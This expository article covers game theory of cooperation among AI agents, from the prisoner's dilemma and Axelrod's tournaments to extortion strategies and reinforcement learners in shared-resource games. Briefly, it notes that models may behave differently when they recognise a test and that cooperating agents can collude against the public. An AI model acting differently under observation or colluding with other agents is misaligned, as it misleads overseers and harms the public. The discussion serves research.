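# Whether cooperation among AI systems grows or decays over long interaction

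## Cooperation, trust and three ways they change over time

Researchers in game theory and AI safety study how cooperation among AI agents changes over repeated interactions, and why. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. In recent research it is usually a language-model agent, which is a large language model with a goal, a memory and the means to act repeatedly. When such agents interact repeatedly, each often has the chance to gain at another's expense. Their cooperation may compound (rise over rounds, training or generations), persist at its initial level, or erode.

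In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described working groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare. Companies have since begun to hand routine buying to agents. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that agents already negotiate supplier contracts. In November, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reported that Amazon now lets companies set a budget and rules within which an agent can buy software without a person's approval. One executive told Shao that agents would take on more of the small, high-volume purchases, while people would stay involved in deals of seven figures and up.

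Suppose two manufacturers each run a purchasing agent, and the two agents trade every morning. Each firm has a surplus of a part that the other lacks, so the agents have agreed to swap. Each agent has to choose whether to send sound parts or rejects before it learns what the other has chosen. On the first morning, both send sound parts. Will they still be doing so a year later?

### The prisoner's dilemma

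The two agents face a social dilemma: each gains by acting selfishly, but both do worse if both do so. The standard version for two parties is the prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor questions two accomplices in separate cells and offers each of them leniency for a confession. Staying silent is the cooperative choice, and confessing is defection. For the purchasing agents, sending sound parts is cooperation and sending rejects is defection. The usual payoffs are these, with the first agent's points before the second's:

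| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection is therefore the better choice whatever the partner does, and two agents that both follow this reasoning get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Any payoffs in the same order create the same problem. Game theorists usually also require two rounds of mutual cooperation (6 points) to beat one round as the exploiter and one as the victim (5 points), so that players gain nothing by taking turns.

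Cooperation in this sense benefits only the players. The two prisoners have robbed a bank, so the public loses when they stay silent. Hammond and colleagues call cooperation among AI agents "collusion" where people do not want it, such as in competitive markets.

### What repetition makes possible

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a game of this form 100 times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025) recounts what John Nash wrote to them about it. Nash distinguished games with a known last round from games in which another round is always possible. He also described a strategy now called Grim, in which a player cooperates until the partner defects once and then always defects.

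Grim makes the value of a future easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that another round follows the present one, and let both agents play Grim. An agent that always cooperates expects 3 points in each round, and the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − p), so it expects 3/(1 − p) in all. An agent that defects today gets 5 points now and 1 point in every later round, which comes to 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when

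3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is a defector's immediate gain, and the denominator is the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a partner and for mutual defection. At p = 0.9, the agents expect ten rounds, and cooperation earns 30 points while defecting at once earns 14. At p = 0.2, cooperation earns 3.75 points and defecting at once earns 5.25. The comparison is the same in every round, so an agent with no reason to defect now will not have one later unless p changes.

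A known last round undermines cooperation. In that round, the agents have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. People seldom follow it that far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of known length behave much as they do in games of uncertain length until the final few rounds.

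The threshold of 0.5 also assumes that each agent is sure of the other's strategy. If an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to play Grim or to always defect, it risks sending sound parts and getting rejects back, so the threshold rises to 0.6.

Above the threshold, cooperation is possible, but so are many other outcomes. The folk theorem describes these outcomes as Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. For any fraction between zero and one, if the players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they both cooperate in that fraction of the rounds. Permanent defection is an equilibrium however long the game lasts, because an agent that cooperates with a partner that always defects gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. The theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium two agents will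 reach.

People in laboratory games don't always cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from fifteen papers. Where the chance of another round was 0.75, cooperation could be an equilibrium under every set of payoffs in the data, but the share of people who cooperated in the first round of their seventh game ranged from zero to 76 percent, depending on the payoffs. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating made sense even for a player who seriously doubted that their partner would cooperate.

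### Disposition, strategy and the measurement of trust

Two agents that both cooperate for a hundred mornings may do so for different reasons. One may have a cooperative disposition, meaning that it tends to cooperate across situations, even when the incentives favour defecting. The other may cooperate as a strategy, because the calculation above favours it, and will stop when that changes. Anyone who relies on them can expect only the first to send sound parts on the last day of the contract.

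In software, a disposition to cooperate is harder to distinguish from calculation than it looks. The philosopher Peter Danielson treats a conditional strategy as a program that defines a kind of player, so a rule such as "cooperate with those who would cooperate in return" is part of what the agent is. On that view, a disposition can be conditional and still be stable. It differs from mere calculation in how the agent behaves when the reward for cooperating disappears. An experimenter can find that out only by removing the reward, for example by announcing the last round or hiding the agent's choice from its partner.

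Without such a change, it is hard to tell why models cooperate at a high rate. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, could send each other messages, and did not know when the game would end. They cooperated in 89 to 95 percent of their valid choices through round 15. Either a cooperative disposition or a sound calculation by models that expected the game to go on would produce that rate.

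An experiment in *SODE* (2026) added a prompt that stressed the long run. With the prompt, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) cooperated more steadily with a generous partner. A model with only ordinary training to follow instructions hardly changed. The reasoning model's cooperation thus depended in part on how far ahead it looked, which suggests a strategy. The other model may have had a fixed disposition, or it may have failed to use the information in the prompt.

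The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, makes a related distinction between cooperative capabilities (what a system can do) and cooperative propensities (what it tends to do). Some propensities, such as a tendency to punish, can protect cooperation in one setting and start a conflict in another. Its *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns against predicting real behaviour from a simulated game unless the experimenters know what caused the cooperation or defection in it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a game far removed from their ordinary work is easy to recognise as one. The foundation would rather measure the underlying capabilities and propensities one by one.

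Most experiments measure behaviour, and they treat trust as an action that leaves an agent worse off if its partner does not respond in kind. The most common measure is the cooperation rate, the share of all choices that are cooperative. This rate can overstate how often two agents cooperate with each other. If each cooperates in 60 percent of rounds, both may cooperate in as few as 20 percent.

The trust game measures cooperation on a finer scale. The first player receives a sum and passes any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the second player returns as much as it likes. The share the first player passes measures its trust, and the amount the second returns shows whether it deserved that trust.

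In experiments with larger groups, the members often share a resource that regrows, such as fish in a lake, and experimenters record whether it survives and for how long. One heavy user can ruin the resource even if everyone else holds back, so its survival is a measure of the group and may be a poor guide to how any one member behaved.

### Three channels of change

A measure taken once cannot show whether cooperation is growing or decaying, and a change between two measurements can come about through three channels.

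**Memory within an interaction.** An agent acts on what it has observed so far. The purchasing agent that received rejects on Tuesday sends rejects on Wednesday. This is direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner as that partner has treated you. In a language model, this adaptation is in-context learning. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change, so deleting the record of the interaction removes the effect.

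**Learning that alters the agent.** Training changes the agent itself, and the agent carries the change to new partners. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which actions followed by higher reward become more likely. People learn from game to game in a comparable way, and whether they become more or less cooperative depends on the game. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often people cooperate in the opening round as they gain experience. With a 0.895 chance of another round, the estimate rose from 62 percent in the first game to 81 percent in the fifteenth. With a 0.105 chance, it fell from 49 to 20 percent. Their earlier paper, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, reported the same decline in their own experiments wherever cooperation could not be an equilibrium.

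**Selection among agents.** Users or designers keep and copy the agents that score well and drop the others, so the population can change even if no individual agent does. For example, a firm is selecting among agents when it replaces its purchasing agent with whichever product earned its competitors the most.

Cooperation can grow in one way while it decays in another. Suppose a tenth of the agents in a mixed population play Grim and the rest always defect. Agents are paired at random, and each pair plays ten rounds on average (p = 0.9). Two Grim players earn 30 points each. A Grim player that meets a defector loses the first round, defects from then on and ends with 9 points, while the defector gets 14. Two defectors earn 10 each.

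Nine in ten of a Grim player's relationships thus collapse after one round, so cooperation appears to erode if you look only at each pair's record. But Grim players earn 11.1 points on average and defectors earn 10.4, so Grim spreads if firms copy the higher earners. This happens whenever Grim players make up more than one-seventeenth of the population, about 6 percent.

Agents that cooperate unconditionally show the reverse. They never change their behaviour, so their cooperation persists in every relationship. But defectors outscore them in every mixture of the two, and selection removes them from the population.

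### How AI agents differ from people

Much of the theory was written with people in mind, and AI agents differ from people in ways that affect all of these channels. One difference is that AI agents can be copied. As Hammond and colleagues point out, developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. When a person learns to distrust others, only that person changes, but when a developer retrains a model, every copy that takes the update changes. Copies also meet each other. A program that always defects may do well among trusting strangers, but it earns only 1 point a round against its own copies.

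People's memories of old slights blur over time. *The Memory Curse* (2026) describes how language-model agents instead work from word-for-word transcripts that do not fade, and reports that a longer visible history made cooperation worse in many of the settings tested. An accidental defection from months ago can remain in the record as clearly as this morning's exchange, and the damage it does depends on how forgiving the agent's strategy is.

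Finally, a firm can replace its agent overnight, which can push the chance that a defection is punished below the threshold of 0.5. Suppose the chance of another exchange is 0.6, enough to make cooperation the better choice, but each night the other firm has a one-in-five chance of swapping its agent for a new one with no record of past dealings. The chance that a defection today is punished tomorrow is then only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and defecting becomes the better choice. If the new agent inherits its predecessor's records, or can look up the partner's reputation, the chance returns to 0.6 and cooperation is again the better choice.

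## Axelrod's tournaments and what happened when strategies evolved

The calculations so far set one strategy against one or two others. A deployed agent may meet many kinds of partner, and a strategy that scores well with one may score badly with another. In 1979 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, began testing strategies against many rivals. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another.

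### The two tournaments

Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) reports that fourteen entries came from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, and that Axelrod added a program that chose at random. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself for exactly 200 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two programs would score 600 each if they always cooperated and 200 each if they always defected. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted the winner, tit for tat, which was the simplest entry and averaged 504.5 points. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

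The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is never the first to defect, except possibly in the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401.

Axelrod sent his analysis of these results to everyone who entered the second tournament. It drew 62 entries from six countries, many of them from computer hobbyists. Anyone could have submitted tit for tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again. Under the rules, each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so that programs couldn't know when a game would end. In practice, Axelrod drew five game lengths beforehand and used the same five for every pair. They averaged 151 rounds, so two programs that always cooperated would average 453 points each per game. Tit for tat averaged 434.73, less than a point ahead of the runner-up. The average across all programs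 rose from 2.10 points a round in the first tournament to 2.60 in the second, because the entrants had learned from the first that cooperation led to higher scores.

Chance affected who won the second tournament. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving program code to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in 1980, won 31 percent.

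A strategy's result depended more on the other entrants than on luck. Axelrod found that tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came twenty-fourth. One of its opponents there, Tester, defected in the first round. If its partner retaliated, Tester went back to cooperating and then played tit for tat. Otherwise, it soon began defecting every other round. Tit for two tats never retaliated against Tester, because Tester never defected twice in a row.

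When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 strategies, tit for tat dropped out of the top sixteen. Most of the leading strategies had been trained by computer to play the game. They cooperated with one another and exploited weaker strategies. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every type of tournament.

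### Winning without beating anyone

Tit for tat cannot outscore its partner in a game, and it never did in either tournament. It defects only in response to a defection by its partner, so it has always defected either as often as its partner or one time fewer. The scores differ only when one player defects alone, which gives the defector 5 points and the other player none. Tit for tat therefore finishes either level or exactly 5 points behind. In one game of the first tournament, it lost 236 to 241 to Joss, a program that played tit for tat but defected without provocation one time in ten.

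Tit for tat won the tournaments because the ranking was based on total points. It established long runs of mutual cooperation with many different partners, while its rivals narrowly beat some partners and spent hundreds of rounds in mutual defection with others. Joss beat tit for tat with 241 points, but would have scored 600 through steady cooperation.

Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the scores from the first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* and found that tit for tat's win depended on how the programs were ranked. (Rapoport had co-written the entry that came sixth.) Tit for tat came last when programs were ranked by the number of partners they beat. The researchers also split the fifteen programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit for tat won 11 percent of these contests,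 and the original runner-up won 30 percent. In a tournament among the eight nice programs, tit for tat tied for last place, because the only differences in score came from defections in the closing rounds.

These objections weaken the claim that tit for tat is the best strategy in general. They weaken the case for niceness less, because the eight nice programs won 99.7 percent of the regrouped contests.

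Total points are also the natural measure when users copy whatever earns the most. Axelrod simulated this copying with the programs from his second tournament. In each generation, the number of copies of a program was proportional to its average score against the current mix. By the fiftieth generation, the bottom third of the programs had almost vanished. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about two hundred generations by exploiting weak programs. Its score fell as those programs disappeared, and by the thousandth generation it had died out too. Tit for tat was then the most common program and was still growing faster than any other. Researchers have since applied similar selection to strategies written by language models.

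### What a single mistake does

Axelrod's programs always made the move they had chosen and received an accurate record of their partner's move. Real exchanges contain noise, meaning accidental or misread actions. Suppose the two purchasing agents both play tit for tat and a packing error puts rejects in the first agent's shipment.

| Round | First agent | Second agent | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
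| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

The agents keep taking turns defecting, each averaging 2.5 points a round, until another mistake interrupts them. If the agent due to defect cooperates by mistake, mutual cooperation resumes. If the agent due to cooperate defects by mistake, both have defected, and each then keeps copying the other's defection, earning 1 point a round. A mistake during mutual cooperation or mutual defection starts the alternation again.

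The long-run average follows from this. Any mistake ends whichever pattern the agents are in, so each pattern lasts equally long on average. Every second pattern is alternation, and the rest divide evenly between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The agents therefore spend half their time alternating and a quarter in each of the other two:

½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Without noise they would get 3. Two agents that tossed a coin in every round would also average 2.25. If the game is long enough, making mistakes rarer delays the decline but does not change this average.

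Axelrod reran the first tournament with noise, a 1 percent chance that a program would misread its partner's move. Tit for tat still came first, because most of its rivals forgave even less. The second tournament had stronger competitors. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1 percent of the moves in that tournament, the average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 percent and tit for tat dropped below tenth place. Borufsen's entry, which resembles tit for tat but has extra rules for getting out of alternation and mutual defection, finished ahead of tit for tat.

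### How much forgiveness is safe

An agent can end a cycle of retaliation by sometimes cooperating after its partner defects. Generous tit for tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with some fixed probability g after its partner defects. A higher g ends these cycles sooner, but the agent then punishes an exploitative partner less often.

Consider a partner that defects once, in a long game, and then returns to cooperation. It gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3). In the next round, generous tit for tat retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the partner then gets 0 instead of 3. The defection does not pay as long as

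3(1 − g) ≥ 2, which simplifies to g ≤ 1/3.

A partner that always defects averages 5g + 1(1 − g) = 1 + 4g points a round, which is at most 3 as long as g is no more than 1/2. The other limit, 1/3, is stricter, so under the standard payoffs generous tit for tat can forgive at most one defection in three.

At that rate, a mistake between two generous players leads to two retaliations on average. The pair loses 1 point for the mistake and 1 for each retaliation, because the two players together score 5 points when one defects alone and 6 when both cooperate. If each player errs in 1 percent of its choices, the pair loses about 3 points every 50 rounds, and each player averages about 2.97 points per round.

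The limit of one third assumes that the game will almost certainly continue. If the chance of another round is p, the game may end before any retaliation, and the condition becomes 3p(1 − g) ≥ 2. At p = 0.9 the highest safe rate is about 0.26. It falls to zero at p = 2/3, and below that even ordinary tit for tat is not stable. Grim, which never forgives, can sustain cooperation down to p = 0.5. Tit for tat needs a higher p because it punishes each defection for only one round, so a partner can alternate between defecting and cooperating.

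Win-stay, lose-shift, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund brought to prominence in 1993, repairs mistakes differently. A player repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points, and changes it if the move earned 1 or 0. After a mistaken defection, the agent that defected has earned 5 and defects again, while its partner has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation, two rounds after the mistake. The pair loses 5 points in the process, more than the average of 3 lost with the generous player, but the repair does not depend on chance.

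Win-stay, lose-shift also exploits partners that never retaliate. If it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. It does badly against a partner that always defects. Both 0 and 1 count as losses, so it switches every round and alternates between earning 0 and 1, while the defector alternates between 5 and 1, an average of 3. Two players of win-stay, lose-shift also earn 3 per round with each other, so under the standard payoffs the defector's gain in the first round puts it ahead in any game that might end. If mutual cooperation earned 3.5 instead of 3, the strategy would resist defectors whenever p was at least 0.6.

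### Why no strategy is safe for good

Axelrod argued that cooperation worked like a ratchet, because once reciprocating players filled a population, even a cluster of exploiters could not displace them. His proof covered newcomers that score higher than the established players, but not newcomers that score the same. His simulation could not introduce equal-scoring newcomers either, because it only changed the proportions of the submitted programs from one generation to the next.

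In a population of tit-for-tat players without noise, an agent that always cooperates scores the same as everyone else. Selection therefore favours neither strategy, and the number of unconditional cooperators can rise by chance, a process called neutral drift. As it rises, the cooperation rate stays at 100 percent, but fewer agents remain who would punish a defector.

Suppose again that each pair plays ten rounds on average (p = 0.9), so that cooperators of either kind earn 30 points with each other. A single defector earns 14 points from a tit-for-tat player, as it did from Grim, but 50 from an unconditional cooperator. While almost everyone plays tit for tat, the defector does worse than everyone else. Once unconditional cooperators exceed four-ninths of the population (about 44 percent), the defector averages more than 30 points and begins to spread. With noise, the population reaches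 that threshold sooner. A mistake between two tit-for-tat players starts a run of alternating retaliation, but a mistake between a tit-for-tat player and an unconditional cooperator leads to at most one retaliation, because the unconditional cooperator never retaliates. In games of this length, unconditional cooperators therefore earn slightly more from tit-for-tat players than tit-for-tat players earn from one another, so selection favours the agents that never punish.

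Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that when the game is likely enough to continue, no strategy without a random element can resist every possible combination of newcomers. In 2005 Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Nowak modeled finite populations with three strategies (always defect, tit for tat and always cooperate), rare mutations and a small payoff reduction for tit for tat because it requires record-keeping. The populations cycled from defection to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection, but they could still spend most of their time at tit for tat.

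The same route appears when simulations allow many more strategies. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe "indirect invasions", in which a harmless new strategy makes it possible for a harmful one to invade. These account for more than 80 percent of the transitions in populations above 500, and up to 100 percent in populations of 1,000. The cycles appear only in long simulations, so a short run can make cooperation look permanent.

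### Extortion and generosity

For three decades, most researchers assumed that no simple strategy could force a partner to accept an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of strategies that do. Each needs to remember only the last round, and it fixes a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the partner does. An extortion strategy enforces

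(extortioner's score − 1) = k × (partner's score − 1),

where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and k is the extortion factor. Tit for tat is the fair case, with k = 1.

For k = 3, one such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

| Last round | (Own points − 1) − 3 × (partner's points − 1) | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
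| Only the partner cooperated | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the extortioner's previous move (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection) plus the middle column divided by 26. Over a long game, the extortioner switches from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, so these adjustments must average zero. The middle column must therefore also average zero, which is the relation above with k = 3.

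The extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 against a partner that always cooperates. The partner averages 21/11, or 1.91, points per round, and the extortioner averages 41/11, or 3.73. Any other strategy lowers the partner's score, and if it always defects, both get 1.

Press and Dyson's result depends on a long game, an extortioner that does not change its strategy, and a partner that simply adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score. A reinforcement learning program can be such a partner, so extortion can influence what it learns. In their simulations with k = 5, every such partner ended up giving the extortioner its maximum score, though they did not prove that this always happens. A longer memory does not help the partner. A partner that recognises the extortion can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, in the hope that the extortioner will relent.

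People sometimes refuse to give in to extortion. In a laboratory experiment by Christian Hilbe and colleagues, people cooperated only half as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the generous programs earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) disputes that finding and suggests the participants had too little opportunity to learn that giving in would pay.

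Extortion does badly when the extortioners are copied, because the copies meet each other. Two extortioners end in permanent defection. A generous strategy of the same mathematical family ties the scores to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and takes the larger share of any shortfall. With a factor of 2, the generous player falls twice as far below 3 as its partner does. Combining the two relations gives the scores when the strategies meet:

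| | Against an extortioner (k = 3) | Against a generous player (factor 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner earns** | 1 | 2.2 |
| **Generous player earns** | 1.4 | 3 |

The extortioner outscores the generous strategy by 2.2 to 1.4 when the two meet. But the generous strategy earns more against either kind of partner than extortion would, so it spreads in any large population of the two. In a population of only two agents, one of each kind, the extortioner would score higher, so selection would favour it.

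Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, biologists at the University of Pennsylvania, reported in 2013 that selection disproportionately favours generous strategies even when populations can draw on the full range of strategies for the repeated game. Under some conditions, generous strategies outperformed win-stay, lose-shift. Generous strategies also did well in tournament play. When Knight and colleagues added strategies from a later contest to Axelrod's second field, the generous strategy in the table came first, generous tit for tat with a forgiveness rate of 0.33 came third, and tit for tat came fourth.

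Extortion can still help a population out of universal defection. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that an extortioner among defectors earns the same long-run average as they do, so it can spread by neutral drift. Extortioners reward cooperation a little, which gives cooperative newcomers a foothold they would not have among defectors. Extortion could also last if extortioners recognised their own copies and cooperated with them. *The Art of War* (2015) cites work by Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showing that strategies of Press and Dyson's type are generally unstable under evolution but can be effective with such recognition. The advantage would probably be brief, since other strategies could evolve to defeat the recognition.

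### When the payoffs evolve too

These results all assume fixed payoffs. But partners who have cooperated for a long time often raise the stakes, as when two firms that have swapped cheap parts for a year begin to swap expensive ones. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let payoffs and strategies evolve together and found that the higher stakes that follow successful cooperation can destroy it.

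Stewart and Plotkin used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player C and gives its partner a benefit B. Populations of 100 started with B = 3 and C = 1, and players tended to copy others who earned more. With these payoffs fixed, cooperation soon became common. Stewart and Plotkin then let mutations change the payoffs, but a larger benefit also carried a larger cost. In their main example, each extra unit of cost brought 1.25 units of benefit.

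Among cooperators, selection favors a mutation that raises the stakes, because it increases B − C, the net gain from mutual cooperation. But it also lowers the ratio of benefit to cost. When C rises from 1 to 7, B rises from 3 to 10.5, so the net gain grows from 2 to 3.5 while the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. The highest forgiveness rate at which generous tit for tat can resist invasion in this game, 1 − C/B, therefore falls from two-thirds to one-third. Strategies that were safe at the old stakes become exploitable, and defectors take over. In many of the simulations, the average payoff fell even as the reward available for mutual cooperation kept rising.

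The collapse also occurred when selection was weak and when payoffs mutated less often than strategies, but it depended on how benefits and costs were linked. Cooperation remained stable if the benefit could grow while the cost stayed the same. It even became more common when costs rose faster than benefits, although cooperators then earned less. In another variant, a cooperator whose partner defected could recover part of the lost benefit. Cooperation collapsed there too, but the game then became one in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector, and most of the population settled into alternating between cooperation and defection.

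## Reinforcement learners sharing simulated resources

People wrote the strategies in Axelrod's tournaments, and selection then changed how common each one was. A reinforcement learner finds its own strategy by trial and error, starting from random actions. Since 2017 researchers have trained groups of these learners in small video-game worlds where they share a resource, usually apples. Cooperating in these worlds takes many steps, such as walking to a river and cleaning it. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the name "sequential social dilemmas" for such games. In them, "cooperation" and "defection" describe an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, rather than any single action.

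### Why selfish learners drift into defection

The simplest way to train a group of agents is independent learning. Each agent learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment, even though they are learning too.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how reinforcement learners can come to defect. Two agents that start by choosing at random each cooperate half the time, so with the usual payoffs each averages 3 points when it defects and 1.5 when it cooperates. Both therefore learn to defect more often, and defection still earns more as they do. Their average reward drops from 2.25 points to 1, but the learning method does not connect that drop to the learner's own defections. A learner that remembers earlier rounds could discover that defection brings retaliation, but only if its partner already retaliates, which a partner acting at random does not do.

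Recent experiments still show this pattern. Son, Hailes and Musolesi trained 32 independent learners that played the dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours on a network (*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, 2026). Each agent saw only its partner's last move. On random networks where more than about a fifth of all possible pairs were neighbours, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Agents with fewer neighbours cooperated more.

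Letting the agents choose their partners also helped, but showing them the partner's identity could undo the benefit. When agents saw an identity and one past move, fewer than 30 percent of interactions were mutually cooperative. Defectors could pick out the agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. When agents saw five or ten past moves, the share rose above half.

Shared resources add two difficulties. The damage from overuse appears long after the reward, so a learner has trouble connecting the two. Cooperation may also achieve nothing until several agents try it together. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tested learners in a game called Escape Room, where at least three of five agents must pull a lever in the same step to open a door. An agent that pulls always loses 1 point, whether or not the door opens, while each agent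 standing at the open door gets 10. The group can earn 17 points per attempt, with three agents at the lever and two at the door. Selfish learners never learned to pull and earned about zero.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of independent learners in two games. In one, Gathering, the agents collect apples that are worth 1 point each and grow back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game temporarily. A hit earns no points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to keep the apples for itself. The researchers treated frequent firing as defection.

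"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" (Leibo et al., 2017) studied a game in which two agents collect apples and can fire a beam to remove each other temporarily. The study varied how quickly apples grew back and how long removals lasted, training agents for 40 million steps in each setting. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or removals were long. When apples grew back very fast, the agents stayed peaceful because one agent could not eat them all and gained nothing by removing its rival. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

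In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a third. When one of them touches the prey, every hunter within a certain distance is rewarded, and the reward is larger if both are that close. Defecting means hunting alone. Agents hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the reward distance was greater. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one agent found the prey and waited for its partner.

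To check that these games were social dilemmas, the researchers played cooperative and defecting policies against each other and put the average scores in a two-by-two table. Both games produced prisoner's dilemmas, so an analysis based on the payoffs alone would treat them alike. But agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

The explanation is that a more capable learner gets better at the behaviour that is harder to learn, whether or not that behaviour is cooperative. An agent can gather apples while ignoring its rival, but hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy and coordinating with a partner takes skill. The networks were tiny by current standards (the default had two layers of 32 units), so the experiment cannot show how large the effect would be in a modern system. It is still evidence against assuming that more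 capable agents will be either more or less cooperative.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both of these games. This contrasts with the earlier calculation with Grim, where a longer future favours cooperation because the partner will punish a defection. In Gathering, the reason is probably that the reward for an attack comes later, when the attacker has the apples to itself.

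### Cleanup and Harvest

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended this work to groups of five and introduced two games that researchers still use.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a river some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and above a certain level none grow. Each game starts with waste just above that level. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if they all stay, there are no apples to eat.

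In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 5 percent chance of growing an apple if at least three apples remain close to it, a 0.5 percent chance if only one remains, and no chance if none remain. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch therefore destroys the patch for everyone. Agents cooperate by limiting how many apples they eat, much as language models managing a shared fishery cooperate by limiting their catch.

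Agents in both games can fine each other, which takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target. Ordinary selfish learners failed in both games.

### A penalty for unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues changed what the agents were trained to maximise. They borrowed a model of inequity aversion from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike earning less than others and also dislike earning more. Agent i is trained on

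uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

Here rᵢ is the reward that agent i has just received from the game, N is the number of agents, and each sum runs over all the other agents j. The quantity e is a running total of an agent's recent rewards, which shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step before the new reward is added. Agents compare these totals because they eat at different moments, so comparing rewards from single steps would mean little. The α term penalises an agent for being behind, which the researchers loosely call envy, and the β term penalises it for being ahead, which they call guilt.

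Suppose one agent's running total is 6 and the other four have 2 each. With β = 0.05, the leader loses (0.05/4) × 16 = 0.2 points in that step. With α = 5, each of the others loses (5/4) × 4 = 5 points. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with these two weights. The two terms helped in different games:

| | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleanup** | Large gain, but only if most of the group has it | No gain |
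| **Harvest** | Small gain | Large gain, even if only one agent in five has it |

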